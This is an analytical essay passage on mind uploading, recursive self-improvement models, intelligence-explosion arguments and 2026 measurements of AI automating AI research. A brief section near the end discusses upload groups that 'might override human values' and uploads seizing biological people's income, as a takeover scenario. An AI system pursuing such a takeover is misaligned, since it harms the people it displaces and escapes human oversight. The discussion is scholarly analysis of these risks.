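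The size of the risk has to matter, and so does the size of the gain. If staying biological is worth *B*, uploading successfully is worth *U*, and the chance of failure is *p*, uploading is the better bet when

(1 − *p*)*U* > *B*

Someone who expects 50 more good years without uploading, and 500 with it, should accept any risk below 90 per cent. If uploading would make her future only a tenth better, she should refuse any risk above about 9 per cent. Agar's conclusion is therefore stronger for a healthy person with good medical care than for someone who is dying.

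An upload faces a version of the wager each time she changes herself. Chalmers's argument that consciousness survives the replacement of neurons applies only when the new parts behave exactly like the originals, and an improvement has to behave differently. If a redesign removed her experience, her reports might not reveal it, and then nobody would think to restore her. The risk may be tiny for a small edit to an upload who was already conscious, but it is harder to dismiss for a redesign that keeps little of the brain's organisation.

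### Whose consent counts?

The altered self's approval is not enough to show that a change was good. She knows what the new life is like, but the edit may have produced her approval. If approval afterwards were enough, the surest way to succeed would be to make her approve of everything, as the hedonistic chess player does.

The earlier self's judgment is also unreliable on its own, because she may refuse a change out of fear or ignorance, or agree to one she cannot imagine. An unaltered copy could live alongside the altered one for a year before anyone else made the change. The unaltered copy would then judge the change by the old values but with much better information.

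Making a change and undoing it also need different kinds of consent. Before the change, only the earlier self exists, so only she can consent. Afterwards, restoring the snapshot would end the altered self's life or suspend it indefinitely, and she may object. The earlier self could leave instructions that override this objection, as some psychiatric patients do for future episodes of illness. That seems fair if the altered self can no longer reason, or if she has edited herself to believe that her dead friends are alive. It seems much less fair if she is lucid and happy and has just stopped caring about her old career.

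The instructions' authority depends on which account of identity is right. If the earlier and later selves are the same person, she is deciding about her own future. If Parfit is right and few psychological connections remain between them, the instructions are closer to one person ordering the death of another. Consent to the redesign also becomes doubtful, because the earlier self would be choosing a life for somebody else, much as parents do.

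Her friends could restore the snapshot on a second computer and let both versions of her live, which would avoid overruling either one. Hanson supposes that when an upload is copied, the original keeps the house, the job and the spouse, and the copy starts from scratch. But here both could claim to be the original, the altered self because her history is unbroken and the restored self because she has the old character.

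## The argument that self-improvement feeds on itself

How far a mind drifts from its original values depends partly on how many rounds of change it goes through. If each round also made the mind better at designing the next, the rounds might come faster and faster, or achieve more each time. The classic statement of this idea comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. His argument is short:

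1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than any person.
3. So it could design machines better than any that people could design.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The second step follows from the definition, but the fourth does not follow from the third, because the series of better machines might level off or take centuries.

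### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into premises that a critic can attack separately. By AI he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and by AI+ one more intelligent than any human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
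3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so Chalmers claims less than most people who expect an explosion. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Lacking the ability doesn't count as a defeater, because then the conclusion would only be that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

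Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, ought to produce it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine that engineers will eventually be able to emulate. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so whether the machine is conscious doesn't matter here.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents who get better at conceiving don't have more intelligent children. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers thinks that even a non-extendible method would probably help researchers find an extendible one.

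The third premise contains Good's reasoning, which Chalmers shows depends on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build another at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. The 49th machine would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

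If the thesis is false, the series may produce little improvement overall. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains never stop, but they compound to a total improvement of only about 21 per cent. He needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence.

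### Thinking faster and thinking better

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which minds think faster without necessarily thinking better. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the speed explosion in 1985, and Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's short version from 1996. If designers run on the computers they are improving, and need two years of subjective time to double the computers' speed, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months, and the infinite series ends within four years.

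An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion could each happen without the other. If each generation of machines were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last but took a century to design, 49 generations would take 4,900 years. If each generation were also twice as fast as the last and needed two subjective years of design work, both speed and intelligence would pass every limit within four years.

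Neither could become infinite, and Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the process somewhere. In Yudkowsky's series, the twenty-first doubling takes one minute. The designers could do two years of thinking in that minute, but somebody would also have to manufacture the chips in that time. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. Chalmers himself claims only that human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits, which leaves room for much more growth.

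### A model of the feedback

Economists have a standard way to describe research whose results affect later research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of ability and *L* is the amount of research effort. The exponent *λ* is the return to effort, which is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder ideas become to find as ability rises. With a fixed number of human researchers and *β* above zero, the percentage gain each year shrinks.

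Now suppose that AI systems do the research, so that effort rises in proportion to ability. Replacing *L* with *A* and dividing by *A* gives the proportional rate of improvement:

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* ∝ *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>

Successive doublings of ability then get faster only if *λ* is larger than *β*. If *λ* = 0.7 and *β* = 0.5, doubling ability raises research output by a factor of 2<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 1.62, and makes the next percentage gain 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.41, times as hard. The next doubling therefore takes 1.41/1.62, or about 87 per cent, of the time the last one took. The whole infinite series of doublings takes 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last.

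| *λ* − *β* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year | First ten doublings together | Later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | All end within 7.7 years of the start |
| 0 | 100% | 1 year | 10 years | Continue at the same pace |
| −0.2 | 115% | 3.5 years | 20 years | Continue ever more slowly |

In the top row, ability becomes infinite on a particular date, so some assumption of the model must fail before then. But ability can change enormously without an explosion. In the bottom row, growth slows down from the start, yet ability still doubles ten times in 20 years, which is a thousandfold increase.

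In the top row, improvements arrive faster even though they get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about research in general. More people can work in parallel, and shared results save them from repeating old work, so progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more effort.

### Do improvements get harder too quickly?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes the most thorough attack on the third premise. He objects to the growth rates that an intelligence explosion would require. Growth would have to keep accelerating while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered. He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence and that the concept of general intelligence makes sense.

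Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and those left are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. He argues that having machines do the research wouldn't help for long, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

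Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by suggesting that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing's work led to the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example doesn't link intelligence to design ability. Turing's machines could not design anything, so the example also doesn't show design ability passing from one generation to the next. These criticisms leave the thesis with almost no direct support.

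Past acceleration is a poor guide to future growth. The world's population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

But the growth model shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, since *β* can be well above zero and still be smaller than *λ*. One of Thorstad's own examples illustrates this. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold. Keeping up the pace therefore took eighteen times as much research effort. Over the same 43 years the number of transistors rose about three-million-fold. For growth to stay steady, *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> has to rise as fast as *A*<sup>*β*</sup>, so

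*λ*/*β* ≈ ln(3,000,000) / ln(18) ≈ 5

If research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated violently.

Thorstad replies that ability does not rise in proportion to hardware. Transistor counts in the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

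Those gains look linear partly because of how people measure them. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will fail for another that uses a logarithmic scale. The model avoids this problem only if *A* measures something that directly affects research, such as how much useful work a system does in a day.

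#### Replies from speed and from software

Yudkowsky's speed argument is one reply to diminishing returns, because the designers think faster as the work gets harder. If each doubling of speed takes one and a half times as many subjective years as the one before, but the designers are also twice as fast each time, each doubling takes 75 per cent as long in calendar time. The series then ends after eight years, instead of the four it would take if the work stayed constant. The doublings slow down only if the work more than doubles each time. Chalmers adds that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

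Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson address the returns themselves in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider only improvements to software, such as better training methods and network designs, which need no new factories. They find that the efficiency of AI software has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which would make *λ* larger than *β*, by the same reasoning as with transistors. If so, progress would speed up if AI systems took over the research, even with a fixed number of computers.

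They measured effort by the number of human researchers. But those researchers also had more and more computers for experiments, which may explain some of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues count both researchers and computers. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the supply of AI chips each roughly tripled every year, and so did software efficiency, by the estimate they use. This makes *λ*/*β* about 1, which puts the model on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

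The estimate could easily move to either side. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies in which software efficiency grows from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training large models, to tenfold a year, for all the methods together. If effort triples each year, the first figure gives a ratio of 0.8 and the second gives 2.1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find the evidence for accelerating returns suggestive but highly uncertain, and argue that new experiments would do more to settle the question than further analysis of weak data.

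### Bottlenecks

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that can't be split among processors limits how much faster the program can run when more are added. Thorstad expects research to face a similar limit, set by the steps that nobody can speed up. In AI research, those steps could include running experiments, training a new model, collecting data, or waiting for a person to judge which idea is worth pursuing.

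Cunningham and colleagues show how such a limit could produce a "growth spurt", a real but temporary acceleration. Suppose a training method has two stages that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it perfectly efficient cuts the total to 50, and any further gain requires someone to improve the first stage. A low ceiling has a similar effect, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed.

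Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think today's agents take only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements. If so, an agent's early results would exaggerate what it could do in a year, because it would make the easy improvements quickly and then have few left within its ability.

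Better algorithms may also be useless without more computers. Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that much of the past progress in AI algorithms has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, an improved algorithm adds nothing until there is enough computing power to take advantage of it, so an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop getting better results. But researchers may have found algorithms of this kind only because they had ever larger computers and no reason to look for others.

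Eth and Davidson accept that experiments and training runs would slow an explosion, but don't think they would prevent it. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. They also shorten training. If a run takes three months and a new method halves the computation, the next run takes six weeks, unless the developers use the saving to train a larger model.

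The feedback could also run through hardware. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software feedback loop from two others, one in which AI improves chip design and one in which it helps produce more chips. These would relieve a shortage of computing power, but they depend on factories and would presumably take longer.

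Even an accelerating loop of software improvement must eventually stop. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models the result as depending on three quantities: how much faster research goes once AI takes it over, whether the pace then rises or falls, and how far software is from its limit. If software were only four doublings from that limit, an explosion would multiply ability by 16 before stopping.

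Chalmers thinks defeaters are a more serious obstacle than any of these. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, where people or machines decide not to build the next system or prevent others from building it. Some resistance has already appeared. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

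### Better at what?

Critics who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity might reject the argument, since AI+ and AI++ would then have no clear meaning. Chalmers replies by restating it without the word "intelligence". He needs a self-amplifying ability, *G*, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with still more. He also needs some ability *H* that people care about and that rises with *G*. For example, *G* might be programming skill and *H* skill at some kind of reasoning. If people can create systems with more of *G* than they have themselves, both abilities should grow explosively.

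This version is more modest than the original. An explosion in programming ability would matter to a doctor only if it also produced better medicine, and nothing guarantees that it would. Chalmers suggests the link could be indirect. For instance, a better programmer need not be happier, but might be better at designing happy systems.

Cunningham and colleagues build the same distinction into their model, separating narrow abilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back on themselves, so AI could improve rapidly at software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check quickly, and much more slowly at everything else. They think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. The acceleration might not stay narrow, because a system searching only for higher benchmark scores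 could come across a method that lets models learn almost anything from fewer examples.

### What measurements show in late 2026

People now try to measure whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Most of the figures come from the companies that build the systems. Anthropic gave several in *When AI builds itself* (2026), which *RSI Is the New AGI* credits with popularizing the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Willison (2026) discusses OpenAI's report on research, which includes a chart of the company's own spending.

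| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | 80%, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, its coding agent | Anthropic, about itself |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Roughly 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic, about itself |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, about itself, using its own models as raters |
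| Research decisions in which the model did better than human researchers | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic, about its own model |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff attribute to Claude | About 4 times | Anthropic's staff, about themselves |
| Productivity gain that technical workers attribute to AI | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers, about themselves, in a survey by the evaluation group METR |
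| Median OpenAI researcher's daily use of coding agents | About $600 in late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February | OpenAI, about itself |

These figures all support the same conclusion, but none of them measures how fast AI is improving. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and spending on agents is a cost rather than a measure of progress. People are also unreliable judges of their own productivity. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, despite the rise in its other figures.

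#### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to turn such evidence into an answer. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating with no growth in staff, computers or other outside inputs, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, *λ*/*β*, which they put at about 1
- the gain in research productivity from a small rise in AI capability
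- the gain in capability from more efficient software, which they put at about 6.5

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive, since 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

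For the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Spread evenly over those points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made the staff about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, and they add that the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, at the top of METR's range for technical workers, the gain per point would be only about 4 per cent.

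An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the benefit per point, though. If almost all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think this benefit has been rising, so their result describes the past year and a half better than the present.

Progress could also speed up even if the feedback stayed below the threshold. The test assumes a fixed number of people and computers, but companies use revenue and investors' money to hire more people and buy more computers. If AI improves faster next year, part of the reason may be that better models brought in the money for more chips.

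Forecasters share this uncertainty. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predictions) gave an 8 per cent chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. That could happen without the growth rate tripling, since a system that builds its own successor might still run into diminishing returns.

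In a METR (2026) note on an earlier version of the economic analysis, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They know least about how much a more capable model adds to research. A company could measure this directly by giving randomly chosen research teams a newer model than the others and comparing the groups' progress.

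## How that argument applies to uploaded people

The first working upload would count as AI by Chalmers's definition, which would satisfy his first premise. His second premise, that something more intelligent than any human would soon follow, needs an extendible method, and Chalmers doubts that brain emulation is one. Improving an emulation makes it match the scanned person more closely, and once the match is good enough, making it closer won't make the emulation more intelligent.

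Chalmers lists several ways uploads could still help. They could run on faster hardware or work in large clusters, and researchers could modify them or use them to study how brains think. But he concludes that emulation would not be enough without some other path to supplement it.

### Faster, more numerous or better

A group of uploads can become more productive by running faster, making more copies, or improving their minds. Only improving their minds counts as self-improvement in the strict sense, but running faster and making copies can speed up the research that leads to it. Fast uploads can also design faster chips to run on, and copies can earn the money to pay for more copies. An economy of uploads could therefore grow explosively without anyone in it becoming more intelligent.

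#### Running faster

Suppose a research project would take an upload ten years at ordinary speed, nine spent thinking and one waiting for physical experiments. If she runs 1,000 times faster, the thinking takes a little over three days, but the experiments still take a year. The project goes only 9.9 times faster, and no increase in her speed could make it more than ten times faster.

| Share of the original time spent waiting | Overall gain for an upload 1,000 times faster |
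|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

Unless she paused, she would live through 1,000 subjective years while the experiments ran. She could spend some of that time planning better experiments. If this let her skip half of them, the overall gain would rise to almost 20 times.

Research on her own mind might involve less waiting than most research, because her brain is a program and the test copies would run as fast as she does. She would still have to wait for new chips, new scans, and experiments on living tissue to find out what the emulation had left out. Sandberg once listed seven things that might limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, including experiments, investment, hardware and communication delays. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* quotes the list to argue against such limits. The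 table shows why even a little waiting matters for uploads.

#### Making more copies

Copying is a cheap way to get a trained adult. Sotala cites estimates that raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, while a copy needs only hardware to run on. He calculates that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked personal computers if the computers were a hundred times faster than those of the time and each copy needed 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. But for an upload he gives an estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second. Even at the bottom of that range, the same computers could run only one upload, at about an eighth of natural speed.

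A thousand copies of one researcher are also less useful than a thousand different researchers. If each of a thousand different people has an independent 1 per cent chance of thinking of the idea that solves a problem, someone will almost certainly think of it. A thousand copies have read the same books and have the same habits of thought, so if the original would have missed the idea, most of them probably will too. If they all think exactly alike, their combined chance is still 1 per cent. Copies are also poor at checking one another's work, because each is likely to overlook the same mistakes.

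The copies would become less alike over time, and Hanson expects members of a very large family of copies to try hard to be different. They could study different subjects, but each would then need years of training, so copying would no longer provide workers who were ready to start. Copies are most useful when the work divides into many separate pieces, such as working on thousands of test problems at once.

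Many problems can't be divided among copies working in parallel, because each step builds on the last. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working on the same thing for ten. Running a thousand uploads ten times faster than a brain would give them ten subjective years per calendar year to build on earlier results, which adding copies would not. But hardware may favour copying. Sotala observes that computers have been gaining more from doing many things at once than from doing each thing faster.

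### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson's forecast relies almost entirely on speed and copying. In his 1994 essay, he assumes that designing AI from scratch will be one of the hardest tasks people ever face, so uploads arrive while the economy still depends on human labour. Since a copy can start work immediately, the upload population could grow as fast as factories could build its brains and bodies, if lenders would finance them. Total wealth would then rise even as wages fell.

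Training workers would resemble developing software, with a large initial cost and a small cost for each copy. If ten years of training cost $1 million and 10,000 employers each wanted a copy of the trained upload, the training would cost $100 per copy. Hanson thinks that if uploading a new person were expensive and copying an existing upload were cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job.

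He recognises that large families of copies might do badly in creative work because their members think alike, but he thinks standardised workers could be an advantage in a trade such as contract law, since clients would know what they were getting. Great speed would be of little use at first, because people learn most jobs by working alongside others, and the first uploads would have human colleagues and machines built for human speeds. Faster hardware would become worth buying as whole communities of uploads adopted the same speed.

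Hanson forecasts an enormous change in the economy with very little change in how anyone's mind works. His uploads could finance and staff their own expansion without ever learning how their brains work. The forecast would lead to an intelligence explosion only if some of them used their time and money to learn this, or to build something other than uploads.

### Is software or hardware the limit?

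How suddenly uploads transformed the economy would depend on how much computing power was available when the first one worked. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this question for AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They were responding to a popular forecast that computers more powerful than the brain would soon be cheap, and that suitable software would follow within two decades.

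According to Sandberg's summary, better hardware helped in many fields, but often less than better software did. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. AI lacked new algorithms, which depended on rare insights and slow experiments.

This led Shulman and Sandberg to the unexpected conclusion that the arrival of human-level software minds is likely to be gradual if it comes early and abrupt if it comes late. If hardware is the limit, the first such mind will need one of the largest computers its makers can afford, leaving little capacity for copies. The population can then grow only as fast as people build more computers. If software is the limit, hardware will continue to improve while researchers search for the missing ideas. If they find them when the best computers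 are 1,000 times more powerful than one mind needs, the same project can run a thousand copies on the first day.

Sandberg thought hardware might limit progress on uploads, which would make their arrival safer, and he suggested speeding up work on scanning. But he warned that if neuroscience held uploading back, spare hardware would accumulate for uploads too. Hanson had argued in 1994 that delaying uploads would make their arrival more sudden and increase the advantage of whoever uploaded first.

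The argument works only if the extra computers are available to run uploads. If they are already running profitable AI systems, an upload's owners will have to outbid the owners of those systems, and may be unable to afford a thousand copies even though enough computers exist.

### Would the first upload be alone long enough?

In Yudkowsky's plan for upgrading himself, the first upload would have centuries of subjective time before anyone else caught up. Hanson discussed a more commercial version of the problem in *Emulations Go Foom* (2008). He expected that developers would fairly easily cut the cost of running an upload by several orders of magnitude, but that further savings would quickly become hard to find. Some project would then start selling uploads once they cost much less than human workers.

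Shulman replied in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) that a project which had reached this point would have a better use for its uploads. It could run copies of its own engineers for less than it cost to hire new ones, and set them to work on making uploads cheaper still. He described their progress with the equation

d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the total researcher-years spent on improving uploads, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research raises *e*, so the same computers can run more researchers. Shulman argued that progress would slow almost to a stop with too little hardware, while ten times the hardware needed for steady growth would produce an immediate explosion. A national government could supply that much hardware from its country's server farms.

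The equation supports a weaker conclusion. Multiplying *h* by ten makes everything happen ten times sooner, but it doesn't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. Suppose *e* rises with the square root of *s*. Each doubling of *s* then takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before, however much hardware there is. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 75 years, or seven and a half years with ten times the hardware. The doublings get shorter only if *e* grows faster than *s*. The equation also treats a million copies working for an hour as equal to one researcher working for 114 years. Sandberg's comparison of large and small teams suggests that this greatly overestimates what the copies would achieve.

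#### Why the leader might not stay ahead

In the discussion that followed, Hanson objected that being good at making uploads doesn't make a company better at finding cheaper ways to make them. Yudkowsky answered that the leader would get its researchers "wholesale instead of retail", so its advantage would keep growing. Hanson replied that this ignored opportunity cost, the revenue the company gives up by not renting its uploads to others. Suppose an upload costs $10 an hour to run and customers would pay $100 an hour to rent her. Each hour she spends on the company's own research costs it $100 in lost revenue, the same amount a competitor would pay to rent her.

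This is a good answer if competitors can rent uploads. Shulman thought the leader would keep its uploads to itself for a time, because selling them would risk giving away the technology. A competitor would then have to use human researchers, who cost more and can't be copied. Even if a competitor with good prospects could borrow as much as it needed, as the economist James Miller argued, it couldn't use the money to hire uploads that nobody would rent out. Keeping the technology secret therefore matters more to the leader than having the most money.

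A head start would also be worth less than an upload's speed suggests. Six months at 1,000 times human speed gives her 500 subjective years, but if human researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting for experiments, she would make only about five years of progress. If hardware was the limit on uploading, she would also be too expensive to run that fast or copy many times. The first upload is therefore more likely to pull far ahead if she arrives late, when computers are plentiful, and if her makers can keep their methods secret.

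Yudkowsky remarked that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity" (FOOM is slang for an intelligence explosion). Hanson agreed, and said that anyone who expected a particular case to be different needed to explain why. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) similarly distinguishes between early leads in AI that fade and those that reinforce themselves.

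#### Secrecy, theft and loyal copies

Publishing the technology might prevent a single project from pulling ahead. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that openness would probably make emulation safer if people can keep the computers that run uploads secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are inevitably insecure. They tentatively favour open research and free software. Theft would also endanger the uploads. Hanson warns that if pirates stole one copy of a person, millions of copies might end up working as slaves.

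Copies could also be dangerous because they work together so well. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related uploads whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, but they might also solve global problems that require cooperation. They would make fuller use of copying than related uploads that competed with each other, although their members would still share blind spots.

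Hanson expected biological people who owned shares in the upload economy to grow richer without working, and thought close integration would make a violent takeover unlikely. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that this is too optimistic, because fast, numerous uploads would find a way to take the income of biological people, who could then survive only on the uploads' charity. Either outcome could occur even if uploads' minds were no better than ours.

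### Which would come first, uploads or AI?

All of these arguments assume that the upload era would last long enough to matter, but it might be very short. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, describes emulation as "not a stable resting point", though possibly a help in building safe AI. An uploaded engineer who wanted to create a more intelligent mind could try to improve either her own brain, which has no documentation, or a designed system whose learning algorithm she could read and change. The runaway growth might then happen in the systems that uploads built, while the uploads themselves changed little.

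Research on uploading might also produce AI before it produces an upload. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, treats copying the brain as a matter of degree. A close copy is an upload, while a system that borrows only a few key insights could be an AI unlike a person. Researchers would spend years scanning insects, mice and parts of human brains before they could run a whole person. They could use the results to design artificial networks, or train networks to imitate recorded brain activity. An AI needs only the ideas that work, whereas a serious fault in memory or emotions might leave an upload unable to function.

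On the other hand, the brain's wiring may suit biological neurons so closely that copying it into much simpler artificial ones gains little. Scans alone might then be of limited use to AI developers, at least until someone also had good models of how neurons behave. One participant in the reading group's discussion compares uploading to stealing a locked-away technology. Slightly better tools for picking the lock don't yield a slightly better machine, but the whole machine becomes available once the lock opens. On this view, brain research could produce few useful systems until uploading suddenly worked.

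A network trained to imitate brain activity would avoid part of the wiring problem, because it wouldn't need to copy the wiring. But this dispute is now largely moot, because capable AI has come before uploads, contrary to the order that Hanson's forecast assumed. Language models gained their abilities mainly by training on human writing, which required no brain scans, and by their developers' own measurements they now do a substantial share of the work in AI research.

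AI progress could still stall, or governments could hold it back, before AI matched people at every kind of work. If neither happened, the first upload would enter an economy that already had fast AI workers that companies could copy. She would have to compete with them for both work and chips. If they did her job as well for less, making a thousand copies of her would bring little profit.

AI might also change how she could modify herself. If AI systems had worked out much of the brain's organisation before anyone uploaded her, she would start with some of the documentation that Moravec's patient lacked. She might be able to choose a tested memory improvement on her first day. But the AI systems would be finding the improvements, so her better memory would speed up the next discovery only if she could still contribute to their research.

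## What a restored copy can gain from earlier copies' records

An upload who starts again from the same snapshot each time can contribute to research only through what she leaves behind. Call the snapshot *S*, and let *R<sub>n</sub>* be the record as the *n*th copy leaves it. Each copy wakes from *S*, reads some of the record, works for a fixed time, adds what she has found and stops. So

*R<sub>n</sub>* = *F*(*S*, *R*<sub>*n*−1</sub>)

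where *F* stands for everything that happens between waking and stopping. *S* never changes, so all progress from one copy to the next has to be in *R*. If someone wiped the record and gave the next copy exactly the same surroundings as the first, she would repeat the first copy's work, including the mistakes.

Other arrangements preserve more than restoring every copy from the same snapshot, *S*. A single copy who keeps running keeps her memories and skills, but she ages and her values may drift. Merging two copies would put both sets of memories into one mind, but no one knows how to do it. Saving a new snapshot after each improvement keeps the skills as well as the notes, but *S* is then a different mind each time. If *S* never changes, each copy loses the skills and memories she gained when she stops, but the next one starts rested, with the original character and as many flexible years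 ahead of her as the first.

*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* gives another reason to go back to the original. It is a fictional user manual, dated 2040, for an upload whose snapshot anyone may download. Other families of uploads in the story train one member and copy the trained version. LoadBear's copies keep distributing the untrained original, because a change that looks good now might turn out to be incompatible with a better one later. They can't untrain a copy, so they would need a fresh one to make the better change.

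### What records carry well and badly

Facts, proofs and code survive the restart almost intact. A proof that took one copy a month to find may take the next copy an hour to check, and the next copy can run a program without reading it.

Notes about failed attempts are even more useful to a restored copy than to an ordinary colleague. She has the same mind as the copy before her and faces the same problem, so she will probably think of the same approach first. If that approach looks promising but takes 30 hours to fail, a one-line warning saves each later copy nearly all of that time.

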